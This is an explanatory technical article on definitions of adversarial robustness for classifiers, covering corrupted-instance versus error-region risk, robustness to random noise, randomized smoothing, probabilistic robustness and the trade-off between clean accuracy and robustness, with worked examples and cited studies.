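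Corrupted-instance risk and error-region risk agree when the true label is constant in every box, since c(x′) then equals c(x). Diochnos and colleagues call this condition "truth proximity". If the classifier is also right on all clean inputs, all three definitions agree. Truth proximity is often a reasonable assumption. In *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, Zhang and Sun (2024) give the example of a spam email that loses a common word such as "just". It is still spam, but the missing word may get it past a filter.

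If the condition fails for some inputs, the damage depends on how many there are. Let s be the probability that the true label changes somewhere in the box around a clean input. The two risks can differ by at most s, because they judge all other inputs alike. There is also a limit in the other direction:

s ≤ corrupted-instance risk + error-region risk

Suppose a point x′ in the box around x has a different true label from x. If the classifier gives x′ its own true label, it fails the corrupted-instance test, and if it doesn't, it fails the error-region test. So if the true label changes within 20% of the boxes, every classifier has a risk of at least 10% under one of the two definitions. More data or better training can't remove this conflict, so developers have to decide which kind of mistake matters.

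### Why can the truth itself have a high risk?

A classifier identical to the true labelling has no error region, so its error-region risk is 0 at every radius. Its corrupted-instance risk, however, is s, which may be large.

Gourdeau and colleagues give examples with binary features, where they limit the number of features the adversary may flip. A box would be of little use, because a radius below 1 allows no change and a radius of 1 allows every change. Suppose the true label is "yes" if an odd number of certain features are 1. One flip among these features always changes the label, so the true labeling function has a corrupted-instance risk of 1. If all inputs are equally likely, a classifier that always returns "no" has a risk of only 1/2.

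The same thing happens if the label is "yes" only when three particular features are all 1. Under a single flip, the true rule fails on the 1/8 of inputs where all three are 1 and the 3/8 where exactly one of them is 0, so its corrupted-instance risk is 1/2. A classifier that always outputs "no" fails only on the 1/8 of inputs whose label is "yes". No classifier does better, because the adversary can pair each of these inputs with a "no" input one flip away.

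Gourdeau and colleagues count this as a drawback of the corrupted-instance definition, and Diochnos and colleagues also object to it. It is a drawback only if the flips change the instance itself. If they only damage the record of it, the constant answer should score best, because one flip can destroy the information that separates the two labels.

### The conjunction study

Diochnos and colleagues measured how far the definitions diverge for classifiers that an algorithm has learned from data. Think of a checklist with 100 items, each ticked or not. Some items are required, and the true label is "yes" only if all of these are ticked. A rule of this form is a monotone conjunction. All possible checklists are equally likely, and the learner doesn't know which items are required. It uses a standard algorithm called FIND-S:

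1. Treat all 100 items as required.
2. Go through the training examples. Whenever one has the label "yes", drop every item that is unticked in it, since that item can't be required.
3. Return a classifier that answers "yes" only if all the remaining items are ticked.

The researchers gave the algorithm 7,232 training examples, enough to ensure a clean error of at most 1% with 95% confidence. They tried 30 target sizes (numbers of required items) between 1 and 100, with 500 runs for each size. Each run used a new random target and a fresh training sample, and they tested the result on another 10,000 inputs. They reported robustness as the average number of items an adversary has to flip before the classifier fails, rather than the risk at a fixed radius.

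With 20 required items, only about one random checklist in a million has the label "yes", so a training set of 7,232 almost never includes one. Without a "yes" example, the algorithm drops no items. For targets of 20 or more items, it nearly always kept all 100, and the resulting classifier labels every checklist "no" unless all 100 items are ticked. Its clean error is still tiny because the true label is almost always "no" too.

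A typical checklist has 50 unticked items. The adversary has to tick all 50 to make this classifier answer "yes", so the corrupted-instance robustness is about 50 whatever the size of the target. The prediction-change robustness was almost identical. The error-region robustness was only about half the target's size, or 10 flips for a target of 20 items, because the adversary only has to tick the required items that are missing. The true label then becomes "yes", so the classifier's "no" is wrong.

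The two definitions differ even more sharply in risk. For a target of 20 items and an adversary with ten flips, the error-region risk is about 59%, while the corrupted-instance risk is about one in a million. The 59% is the probability that a random checklist lacks at most ten of the required items.

Suppose the checklist covers the documents in an application, and an applicant lacks ten of the 20 required ones. If she falsely ticks those ten items, the application is still incomplete and "no" is the right answer. In that case, a classifier that almost always outputs "no" merits its good corrupted-instance score, at least if nearly all applications really are incomplete. But if she obtains the ten documents and then ticks the items, the application is complete and the classifier wrongly rejects it. It would also reject almost every other completed application, and the corrupted-instance score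 doesn't reflect these errors.

The size of the gap also depends on the algorithm. Diochnos and colleagues tested a second one, the Swapping Algorithm, which keeps at most eight items in this set-up. For targets of 20 or more items, its robustness was nearly the same under all three definitions, at about four flips. Ticking the few missing items on its short list changes its output to "yes", while the true label usually remains "no" because other required items are still missing. It was therefore less robust than the FIND-S classifier under every definition. The study also relies on uniformly random checklists, for which a long conjunction almost never gives a "yes". The training set may then contain only "no" labels, which would give a developer little reason to trust the resulting classifier, even if it were robust.

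### Stricter tests of failure

In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018) propose to count a change as a failure of robustness only if it leaves the true label alone. They use a reference classifier g, such as human judgement, in place of the truth. The classifier fails on x if some x′ in the perturbation set meets all three conditions:

- h(x) = g(x), so the clean prediction is right
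- g(x′) = g(x), so the change doesn't affect the right answer
- h(x′) ≠ g(x), so the classifier gets the altered input wrong

A mistake on the clean input counts as ordinary error instead. In the one-feature example, with g as the truth, this strict risk is 1/2 for the classifier that switches at 9 and 0 for the other three. The classifier that always outputs − also gets 0, so the strict risk means little unless one reports the clean error too.

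Suggala and colleagues want to remove an apparent conflict between robustness and clean accuracy. They suppose that g is a Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible clean error. Its strict risk is 0 because it never disagrees with itself, so it minimises clean error plus any multiple of strict risk. There is therefore no trade-off between the two.

The same conclusion holds when the original label is required everywhere in the box, if the Bayes classifier is constant in the box around almost every clean input. Suggala and colleagues call this a margin condition and tested it on data from two squares. The labels are 70% + in the right-hand square and 30% + in the left-hand one, so the best possible clean error is 0.3. The squares are 2 apart, so a boundary halfway between them leaves a margin of 1 on each side. Linear classifiers trained on 100,000 examples for robustness in a box kept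 a clean error of 0.3 up to a box radius of 1. Beyond that radius, the clean error could rise if the training gave enough weight to robustness.

A classifier can still fail badly under the strict definition. Suppose one feature has a mean of +3 or −3, depending on the label, and a million others are pure noise, all with standard deviation 1. The best classifier uses only the informative feature and has a clean error of about 0.13%. A linear classifier with a weight of 3 on that feature and ±0.001 on each of the others has a clean error of about 0.22%. But moving every noise feature by just 0.018 in the worst direction shifts this classifier's score by 18, while a typical score is 9 or −9. It then fails on more than 99% of inputs, although the informative feature hasn't moved. Suggala and colleagues prove more generally that a nearly optimal clean error does not guarantee a low strict risk.

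*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) also requires that the change preserve the true label, but it counts a mistake on the clean input as a failure. The risk of the classifier that always answers − therefore rises back to 1/2. Risk under this definition can't exceed either corrupted-instance risk or error-region risk, because any x′ that counts here also counts under both of those definitions.

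*On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) adapts the radius to each input instead. A classifier must label x correctly and keep that label throughout every ball around x in which a chosen Bayes classifier's label is constant. The radius is therefore smaller for inputs closer to the boundary between two labels.

None of these versions penalises a classifier for giving the correct label, but they all require knowing where the correct label changes. Developers usually don't know this, and if they did, they would hardly need to train a classifier. The 2021 paper states that its loss can't be estimated directly from a data sample, and offers a substitute.

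### Which definition should one use?

Diochnos and colleagues favour the error-region definition as the default because it is the only one of the three main definitions under which a successful attack always produces a misclassified input. They accept that the other two may be useful for estimating risk when nobody knows the true label of x′, but they think the definition should not depend on how risk is measured.

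The error-region definition also allows general theorems. For uniformly random inputs with n binary features, Diochnos and colleagues prove that a clean error of 1% implies an error-region risk of at least 50% if the adversary may flip about 1.17√n features. With 10,000 features, that is 117 flips. The theorem covers every classifier and every true labelling. No similar theorem can hold for corrupted-instance risk, because if 1% of inputs have the label "yes", a classifier that always answers "no" has a risk of 1% however many features the adversary flips.

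The argument for the error region is convincing if x′ is a new input in its own right, but much weaker if x′ is a doctored record, as in the bonus example.

Gourdeau and colleagues conclude that the choice of definition should depend on what we want from robust learning. They used the error-region definition for their theorems, partly because other researchers had studied it less. They consider that definition more relevant when many inputs may lie close to the boundary between labels and the aim is to match the truth there. The corrupted-instance definition suits problems with a clear margin between the classes, or with labels that are stable under small changes. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* also makes the choice depend on the problem.

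Prediction-change risk is useful when stability is itself the goal, or when no labels exist. A bank might want to know how often a rounding difference reverses a loan decision, regardless of which decision was right. The answer depends only on the classifier, so the bank still has to measure the classifier's accuracy separately.

Most work on images uses the original label, mainly because it is the only one available. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) does too. It counts an image as robustly classified if a set of strong attack algorithms finds no failure, since nobody can check the entire ball.

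For images, this assumes that the true label is constant in the ball. Gourdeau's thesis finds the assumption generally sound for CIFAR-10, where classes such as boats and dogs are far apart, but less so for handwritten digits, where a few strokes turn a 3 into an 8. Suggala and colleagues are more doubtful about CIFAR-10 and cite a user study in which large perturbations changed what people saw.

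## Does robustness in the box protect against random noise?

Grain in a scan or static on a sensor is random noise. It adds to each input x a list of numbers δ, which comes from a distribution that takes no account of the classifier. The noise error is the resulting probability of a mistake:

noise error = Pr over x and δ [ h(x + δ) ≠ c(x) ]

If the noise never leaves the box of radius ε, a low corrupted-instance risk guarantees a low noise error, as it does for any other corruption within the box. Each mislabelled x + δ is itself a mislabelled point in the box around x, so

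noise error ≤ corrupted-instance risk

The guarantee works in one direction only, since a low noise error is very weak evidence of a low corrupted-instance risk.

### How much noise fits in a box?

Uniform noise, where each feature moves by a random amount between −ε and ε, stays in the box by definition. Gaussian noise follows the bell curve, which has no upper limit, so each feature has some chance of leaving the box. If at least one feature leaves with probability π, the guarantee weakens to corrupted-instance risk + π. With many features, π depends sharply on the strength of the noise. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 features:

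| Standard deviation of the noise | Chance that one feature stays within ε | Chance that all 3,072 do |
|---|---|---|
| ε/5 | 99.99994% | 99.8% |
| ε/4 | 99.994% | 82% |
| ε/3 | 99.7% | 0.02% |
| ε/2 | 95.4% | about 1 in 10⁶² |

A common radius ε for these photographs is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps. The guarantee then covers Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about one and a half steps, but not four. At four steps, or ε/2, the noise typically pushes about 140 features outside the box, most of them only slightly. The classifier may still label the noisy photograph correctly, but its robustness in the box no longer guarantees this.

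Even for noise inside the box, the limit can be far above the real error. Wang and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network after adversarial training, which fits a network to the worst altered copies that a search can find. An attack, which searches the box for errors, succeeded on 59.9% of the test images, so the corrupted-instance risk was at least that high. Under uniform noise from the same box, the network's error was 11.9%, the same as its clean error.

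### Why does the converse fail?

A linear classifier shows how a network can withstand nearly all noise and still fail at the worst point. That point shifts the score by ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|). Under uniform noise, each feature moves independently with a variance of ε²/3. The variances add up, so the shift in the score has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of

ε √(w₁² + … + w_d²) / √3

If all the weights have the same absolute value w, the worst shift is εdw and the standard deviation of the shift under random noise is εw√(d/3). The worst shift is √(3d) times the standard deviation, or 96 times for 3,072 features. The ratio is large because random changes to the features mostly cancel out, while the worst corruption changes every feature in the harmful direction.

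Suppose the score of a correctly labelled input is five standard deviations from zero. Uniform noise then causes a mistake about once in 3.5 million draws, so a tester who tries a million random perturbations will probably find no mistakes. But the worst corruption causes a mistake at only 5/96 of the radius, or about 0.05ε.

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓₚ and Gaussian noise*, worked out the general relation. They ask how large noise has to be before it changes a prediction with some small fixed probability, and compare this size with the smallest change that can do so. For uniform noise in a box, the ratio is of the order of

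(|w₁| + … + |w_d|) / √(w₁² + … + w_d²)

For a linear classifier with weights w on d features, the ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ is √d if the weights are equal, about 0.8√d if they point in a random direction, and 1 if a single feature decides the label. Random testing works well in the single-feature case. For example, if the boundary is 0.9ε away in that feature, 5% of uniform draws from the box cross it.

The result also covers nonlinear classifiers whose boundary is nearly flat close to the data, and experiments with image networks were consistent with it. In a linear example with 2,500 features and a tolerated error of 1%, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) had already found that random noise had to be at least 15 times as large as the worst-case change.

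The cancellation depends on the features moving independently. Suppose a fault, such as a drift in brightness, adds the same random amount to every feature, drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. If the weights are equal and have the same sign, nothing cancels, and the worst shift is only √3 (about 1.7) times the standard deviation. Results for independent noise can therefore be misleading about faults that affect many features together.

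### Ford and colleagues on noise and nearby errors

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used the same geometry in reverse. They asked how close to the clean input we should expect the nearest mistake to be if a classifier makes some mistakes under noise.

For a linear classifier there is an exact answer. Let D be the Euclidean distance from x to the boundary, and let the noise be Gaussian with standard deviation σ in each feature. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and this part has standard deviation σ however many features there are. The share of noisy copies that cross the boundary is therefore μ = Φ(−D/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable lies below t. Solving for D gives

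D = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, D is 0.23. Unlike D, the typical length of the whole noise vector, σ√d, grows with the number of features. It is 0.17 for three features and 5.5 for 3,072. With 3,072 features, a 1% error rate at that typical distance therefore implies that there is a misclassified point more than 20 times closer to the sample.

A distance of 0.23 spread evenly over 3,072 features is 0.0042 per feature. A linear classifier with equal weights and a 1% error under this noise would therefore fail in a box of radius 0.0042, which is about one brightness step.

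Ford and colleagues tested whether neural networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, follow the linear formula. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network mislabeled 1% of noisy copies, and they ran an attack to find the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the linear prediction. They concluded that errors so near to clean images are to be expected, given how often the networks failed under noise. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network departed most from the formula, with errors farther away than predicted.

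They also applied a theorem that holds for every classifier, linear or not. If the error under Gaussian noise is μ, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of a mistake. To keep the typical noisy copy at least 0.5 away from any mistake at σ = 0.1, a classifier would need a noise error below about 3 in 10 million. However, the theorem concerns distances from the noisy copies, not from the clean image x, so a classifier could in principle make all its mistakes far from x.

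An adversarially trained classifier of handwritten digits came closer to this, as it became more robust to small worst-case changes but not to noise. Ford and colleagues explain that its decision boundary does not fit the linear approximation.

In their experiments, adversarial training and training with added Gaussian noise each improved both kinds of robustness, and they expected the two lines of research to advance together. Later results support this in only one direction. Adversarial training usually helps against noise, but noise training gives almost no protection against attacks in the usual boxes. Wang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on uniform noise from the box of radius 8/255. It classified 92.4% of noisy test images correctly, but only 0.2% of test images attacked within the same box.

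The linear formula helps explain this. With equal weights, a boundary outside that box is at least 1.74 from the sample in Euclidean distance. Under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1, that is more than 17 standard deviations, so the error rate under noise is below 1 in 10⁶⁰. Noise training that lowers this error rate from 1% to 0.01% increases the distance to the boundary only from 0.23 to 0.37.

Ford and colleagues' practical advice, to test defences on random noise, has held up better. They tested several published defences that had seemed robust only because they made errors harder for an attack to find, and none did better under Gaussian noise than an undefended network. A noise test doesn't require searching for errors, so it can detect such defences with little computation. However, a robust network may also fail the test, as the digit classifier did.

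### How can noise produce a guarantee?

Randomized smoothing uses noise to build a new classifier out of an existing one, h, and gives the new classifier a certificate. Wang and colleagues mention it as a way to harden a model after training. It works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the input and add independent Gaussian noise to each.
2. Run h on every copy.
3. Return the most common label.

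Let p be the probability that h gives a noisy copy of x the winning label. If p is above 1/2, the smoothed classifier returns the same label at every point within a Euclidean distance of

σ Φ⁻¹(p)

This holds because moving x moves the whole cloud of noisy copies around it, and there is a limit to how fast the share of the cloud with the winning label can fall. The share falls fastest when h has a flat boundary perpendicular to the movement, as in the linear case. In that case the share reaches 1/2 at exactly this distance, so for any other h it cannot reach 1/2 sooner. If the winning label is also the true one, the smoothed classifier is right at every point within that distance of x.

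With p = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, the distance is again 0.23, which was the distance to the nearest mistake for a linear h. The smoothed classifier's label cannot change within this distance, for any h.

The guarantee is much weaker for a box. The corners of a box of radius ε are ε√d from its centre, so with 3,072 features a distance of 0.23 covers a box of radius 0.0042. More copies help only a little. If all 10,000 noisy copies get the same label, we can be 95% confident that p is at least 0.9997, which raises the certified radius to about 0.006. Stronger noise extends the guarantee, but h must then classify noisier images correctly. Even at σ = 0.25, certifying the box of radius 8/255 would take over a trillion copies of each image.

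### Being right on most of the box

If the worst point is so untypical, a classifier could be allowed to fail on a small part of each box. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, proposed this as a target between average and worst-case performance. An input counts as a failure only if the share of random perturbations that lead to a wrong label exceeds a tolerance ρ:

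probabilistic risk at tolerance ρ = Pr over x [ Pr over δ [ h(x + δ) ≠ c(x) ] > ρ ]

When the noise stays inside the box, this risk is never higher than corrupted-instance risk. At ρ = 0, the two risks differ only if the mislabelled points have probability zero under the noise, as a single point does.

Probabilistic risk also differs from noise error, which averages over all inputs and perturbations. Suppose one classifier mislabels 5% of the perturbations of every input, and another mislabels all perturbations of 5% of inputs and none of the rest. Both have a noise error of 5%. At a tolerance of ρ = 1%, the probabilistic risk is 100% for the first classifier and 5% for the second. At ρ = 10%, it is 0% for the first and 5% for the second, so the choice of ρ can reverse the ranking of two classifiers.

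Robey and colleagues claim two advantages over the worst-case target, one of which is a smaller loss of clean accuracy. They study two normally distributed classes, with uniform noise in a Euclidean ball instead of a box. For any ρ above zero, the gap between the best linear classifier's probabilistic risk and the lowest possible clean error shrinks on the order of 1/√d as the number of features d grows. For the worst-case target, the gap doesn't vanish.

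The saving comes from a far weaker requirement, that the label be correct on most of the box rather than everywhere in it. A linear classifier with equal weights and 3,072 features is correct on 99% of a box of radius ε exactly when it is correct everywhere in a box of radius 0.024ε. When ε is 8/255, the smaller box allows each feature to change by only a fifth of one brightness step. Allowing errors on only a millionth of the larger box raises the smaller radius to just about 0.05ε.

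Zhang and Sun (2024), in *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy*, prove a related result for classifiers in general. Under the best classifier for the probabilistic target, every input that is probabilistically robust is also fully robust in a smaller neighbourhood. They also show that unavoidable label uncertainty limits how well any classifier can meet this target. This limit is less strict than the one for worst-case robustness, and it loosens as the tolerance grows.

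The probabilistic target is also said to need less training data than the worst-case target. Robey and colleagues construct families of classifiers for which the worst-case target needs more examples as a chosen tolerance shrinks, while the probabilistic target at that tolerance needs only a constant number, like ordinary learning. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* repeats in general terms that the probabilistic target needs no more data than ordinary training, but the theorem only shows that such families exist.

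Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2022), in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness*, found families where the saving disappears. These families have a very low VC dimension, a standard measure of how many different labellings a family can produce. For every tolerance, there is such a family on which any learner that must choose its answer from the family fails, even with uniform noise. However many examples the learner gets, there is a distribution on which it has at least a 1 in 7 chance of ending with a probabilistic risk above 1/8, although some member of the family has zero risk on that distribution.

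The sharp cut-off at ρ causes the difficulty. Raman and colleagues show that if the penalty instead rises gradually with the share of bad perturbations, learners can learn every family of finite VC dimension by minimising the average penalty on the training data.

### Which training works best against noise?

Robey and colleagues also designed a training method for their target. It draws random perturbations of each example and concentrates on the share ρ with the highest loss. On CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255, the resulting network was right on at least 99% of perturbations for 88.6% of test images, compared with 82.3% after standard adversarial training and 79.2% after ordinary training. Under attack, however, the new method scored only 0.7%, compared with 47.1% for adversarial training.

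Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built *PRBench*, a benchmark for comparing such methods on equal terms. It covers 229 models with ten network designs, trained by 13 methods on seven datasets. For each model, it records clean accuracy, accuracy under four attacks, performance on random perturbations, training time and the gap between training and test results. They report that adversarially trained models generally do best on random perturbations, as a by-product of training for the worst case.

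That result depends on the benchmark's scores for random noise covering only images that the model labels correctly when clean, so errors on clean images don't lower the score. The table gives results for one network design, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with uniform noise of radius 0.03. The last column multiplies each noise score by clean accuracy to approximate the share of all test images labeled correctly under noise. The product omits only images that the model mislabels when clean but labels correctly under noise.

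| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the strongest attack | Right on at least 99% of noise, among images correct when clean | The same, among all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0% | 89.8% | 85% |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 0% | 94.9% | 89% |
| Robey and colleagues' method | 89.9% | 0% | 92.6% | 83% |
| Standard adversarial | 83.8% | 46.3% | 98.0% | 82% |
| Hybrid | 86.4% | 44.0% | 98.2% | 85% |

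Standard adversarial training ranks near the top by the benchmark's count but last when measured over all images. Training on plain uniform noise ranks first and takes about a tenth as long as adversarial training. The hybrid method, which uses an attack to look for large regions of errors instead of single points, takes more than 50 times as long as ordinary training.

A model that keeps a wrong label under noise isn't robust in any useful sense. This is the argument for leaving out misclassified images, but it is a reason to count them as failures, as corrupted-instance risk does and as Robey and colleagues did. Even so, their method leads adversarial training by only one point in the table's last column, compared with six in their own experiments, largely because the benchmark's version of their method has a lower clean accuracy.

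Adversarial training has a more convincing advantage when the noise is stronger than expected. At a radius of 0.12, four times that used in training, the adversarially trained network labels about 80% of noisy images correctly, compared with about 66% for the network trained on uniform noise. Wang, Webb and Rainforth's results, which count all images, show the same pattern. At about three times the training radius, adversarial training reached 86.1% and noise training 76.0%. But a network trained on the stronger noise reached 89.9%. A developer who knows roughly how strong the noise will be can therefore do better with noise training, and with much less computation.

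*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, September 2026) moves adversarial training closer to the noise target. Its method searches randomly near each image for altered copies with high loss, then gives less weight to the copies with the highest loss. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, the paper compares this method with standard adversarial training on a large network. Among images classified correctly when clean, accuracy under the strongest noise tested rose from 59.0% to 67.1%. Clean accuracy hardly changed, so this was a real gain, but accuracy under attack fell from 24.0% to 17.3%. On CIFAR-10, the method also did better than standard adversarial training under noise and worse under attack.

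### What if nobody knows the noise distribution?

All these noise scores assume a particular distribution, usually uniform or Gaussian with independent features. In practice, developers rarely know the real one. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, propose to allow a whole set of distributions within the box and report the lowest accuracy under any of them. They prove that

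worst-case accuracy ≤ accuracy under the worst distribution ≤ accuracy under any one distribution in the set

If the set contains every distribution in the box, and the distribution may depend on the input, the first two are equal, because the distribution can then put all its probability on a single mislabelled point. Any target milder than corrupted-instance risk therefore requires some knowledge of how the noise behaves.

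To estimate the middle quantity, they train a small network to produce harmful noise. The noise comes from a mixture of bell curves at low resolution, which they enlarge to the size of the image, so neighbouring pixels tend to move together. For an ordinary ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they report the following accuracies among images correct when clean:

| Radius | Uniform noise | Learned noise that may depend on the label | Attack |
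|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 99.7% | 95.6% | 34.9% |
| 8/255 | 99.3% | 86.5% | 6.3% |
| 16/255 | 97.3% | 64.9% | 0.05% |

At the largest radius, the network fails on about 3% of perturbations under uniform noise and 35% under the learned noise, which is also random and stays in the same box. A low failure rate under independent noise is therefore a poor guide to how the network handles faults that affect neighbouring pixels together.

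The accuracies under learned noise are not safe lower limits, because the search may miss worse distributions. It seems to have done so at a radius of 16/255, where the image-dependent noise it found left an accuracy of 84.2% and the image-independent noise left 73.3%. Image-dependent noise includes image-independent noise as a special case, so the true minimum accuracy under it must be 73.3% or lower.

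### A careless source or an opponent?

Noise error is usually the right target when errors come from a non-adversarial source with a known pattern, such as electronic noise in a well-tested sensor. Wang, Webb and Rainforth give the example of a network that diagnoses disease from scans. One version may be correct throughout the box for 80% of patients but often fail under ordinary noise for the other 20%. Another may be correct throughout the box for few patients but right on 95% of noisy scans overall. The second has the higher corrupted-instance risk, but it is better for patients if the first fails on more than a quarter of noisy scans from the other 20%.

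Probabilistic robustness suits cases where each input, not just the average, needs a low chance of failure. For example, a patient with unusual anatomy should not face a 40% chance of a wrong diagnosis, even if other patients' scans are easy enough to keep the average low. Zhang and Sun compare this with aviation, where safety rules keep the probability of a violation below a small threshold rather than requiring it to be zero. The developer must still know the noise well enough to measure a small failure rate.

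Tolerating a small share of mistakes in the box offers little protection against an opponent, even an unskilled one. Suppose 1% of the box around a spam message gets through the filter. A spammer who tries random variations has a 63% chance of success within 100 attempts and an over 99% chance within 500. He can then send the successful version to everyone. An opponent who can search systematically needs far fewer attempts and may succeed even when the share of mistakes is one in a billion. Corrupted-instance risk is the relevant measure against such an opponent because it counts any mistake in the box, however small its share.

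## Why can the most accurate classifier be the wrong one under corruption?

A classifier that is right on every clean input can have a higher corrupted-instance risk than one that always predicts the same label. Suppose an input is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The true label is 1 from 0.50 to 0.54 and 0 everywhere else, and corruption may shift the input by up to 0.03.

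The true labelling has a clean error of 0. Under corruption, it fails on the whole region with label 1, because every point there is within 0.02 of an end. It also fails on the inputs with label 0 within 0.03 of the region, from 0.47 to 0.50 and from 0.54 to 0.57. Its corrupted-instance risk is therefore 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.10. A classifier that always predicts 0 is wrong only on the region itself, so its clean error and its corrupted-instance risk are both 0.04.

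No classifier has a risk below 0.04 here, because the adversary can pair every input x in the region with x + 0.04, whose label is 0, and move both to the point halfway between them, where any classifier gets one of them wrong. To be right on the whole region under corruption, a classifier has to return 1 from 0.47 to 0.57. It then fails on every input with label 0 between 0.44 and 0.60, so its risk is 0.12, which is higher than if it gave up the region.

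The preference depends on the radius:

| Radius | Risk of the true labelling | Risk of always answering 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

When the radius ε is small, the true labelling fails within ε on both sides of each end of the region, a total width of 4ε. Giving the region the same label as its surroundings fails only inside the region, so the total is the region's width. Under the robust target, this second labelling is therefore better for any region narrower than 4ε.

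This preference also depends on planning for the worst case. If the corruption is uniform noise from the box of radius 0.03, the true labelling is wrong 3% of the time and the constant classifier 4%.

The constant classifier misses every case with label 1, which would be unacceptable if that label marked a rare disease. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) warn in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that accuracy totalled over all classes can hide such failures, and suggest maintaining accuracy on each class as a stricter aim. Developers can also weight the errors differently. If a missed case counts more than three times as much as a false alarm, the best classifier in the example returns 1 from 0.47 to 0.57.

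### Clean error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the risk into two parts:

corrupted-instance risk = clean error + boundary error

The boundary error is the probability that the classifier labels a clean input correctly but predicts a different label somewhere in its box. The clean error and the boundary error add up exactly to the robust error, because the boundary error excludes inputs that the classifier already gets wrong. In the example, the true labelling has a clean error of 0 and a boundary error of 0.10, while the constant classifier has a clean error of 0.04 and a boundary error of 0. Choosing a classifier for clean accuracy alone ignores the boundary error.

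The paper's more extreme example divides the range from 0 to 1 into stripes of width ε, labelled alternately 0 and 1. Every input then lies within ε of a stripe with the other label, so the true labelling has a clean error of 0 but a corrupted-instance risk of 1. For a constant classifier, the clean error and the corrupted-instance risk are both 1/2.

In these examples the input determines the label. When it doesn't, even the Bayes classifier makes mistakes, and it is useful to count only the excess over its clean error. For two labels, Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, prove that the excess corrupted-instance risk is at most

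excess clean error + prediction-change risk

and at least half of this sum. Prediction-change risk, which ignores the true labels, is therefore a good measure of what corruption adds. The factor of one half covers inputs whose label is a coin toss. The Bayes classifier is already wrong on half of these, so an adversary who can always cause an error there adds only the other half.

### Erase or retain

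Zhang, Peng and Yang use this bound to work out what robustness costs when labels change gradually. Consider a stretch of inputs where label 1 is more likely on one part and label 0 on another. A classifier has two options:

- It can erase the difference by giving the whole stretch one label. It then disagrees with the Bayes classifier on one part, which raises its clean error.
- It can retain both labels. Its prediction then changes somewhere in the stretch, and the inputs within reach of that change can fail.

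If each part has width h and the probability of label 1 differs from 1/2 by about h there, erasing a part adds about h² to the error, while retaining it adds about r, the radius of the attack. Erasing therefore adds less error than retaining when h is below √r, and more when h is above it. At a radius of 0.0001, this threshold is about 0.01, or a hundred times the radius. In the opening example it was only four times the radius, because the labels were certain and erasing them added more error.

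The total extra error depends on how many such stretches there are. Suppose the probability of label 1 changes at most in proportion to the distance moved, and at most a fraction of about √t of the inputs have a probability within t of 1/2. A distribution can then contain about r^(−1/4) stretches at the threshold width. Each adds about r to the error, for a total of about r^(3/4). This extra error remains even if the learner knows the distribution exactly.

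A classifier that must also keep its clean error close to the minimum has more extra error under corruption. With almost no allowance for extra clean error, it has to retain regions about as narrow as the radius. There can be about r^(−1/2) of these, so the extra error under corruption rises to r^(1/2). Between this strictest case and an allowance of about r^(3/4), an eightfold increase in the allowance halves the extra error under corruption. Larger allowances bring no further benefit. Ignoring constant factors, a radius of 0.0001 gives an extra error under corruption of 0.01 for the strictest allowance and 0.001 for a generous one.

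Zhang, Peng and Yang prove these rates for Euclidean balls. For a fixed number of features d, the same powers of r apply to boxes, because a box of radius r contains the ball of radius r and fits inside a ball √d times as large. They also allow the label's probability to change more abruptly along some features than along others. The most abrupt direction then determines the order of the extra error from corruption. If few inputs have uncertain labels, the extra error is proportional to r.

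Even when clean accuracy and robustness conflict, the conflict can be small. With one feature and a radius that shrinks as 1/√n for n training examples, the best classifier among those with near-minimal clean error has an excess risk of order n^(−1/3), compared with n^(−3/8) without that restriction. Ignoring constants, the restriction increases the excess risk by a factor of n^(1/24), which is less than 2 for a million examples. In a simulation with 400 examples, choosing the amount of smoothing by performance under attack reduced the corrupted-instance risk, with larger reductions at larger radii, and increased clean error only modestly.

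### One reliable feature and many weak ones

With many features, the conflict can arise without narrow regions. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two equally likely labels, +1 and −1. One feature equals the true label with probability p = 0.95 and its opposite otherwise. Each of the other features is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of m times the label, where m is small.

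With 10,000 weak features and m = 0.03, each weak feature alone identifies the label about 51% of the time. Their average is right 99.9% of the time, because the noise mostly cancels. An adversary with a box of radius 0.06 can shift all the weak features so that their mean goes from 0.03 to −0.03, the mean they would have under the other label. The average is then wrong 99.9% of the time. The reliable feature is 1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot flip its sign.

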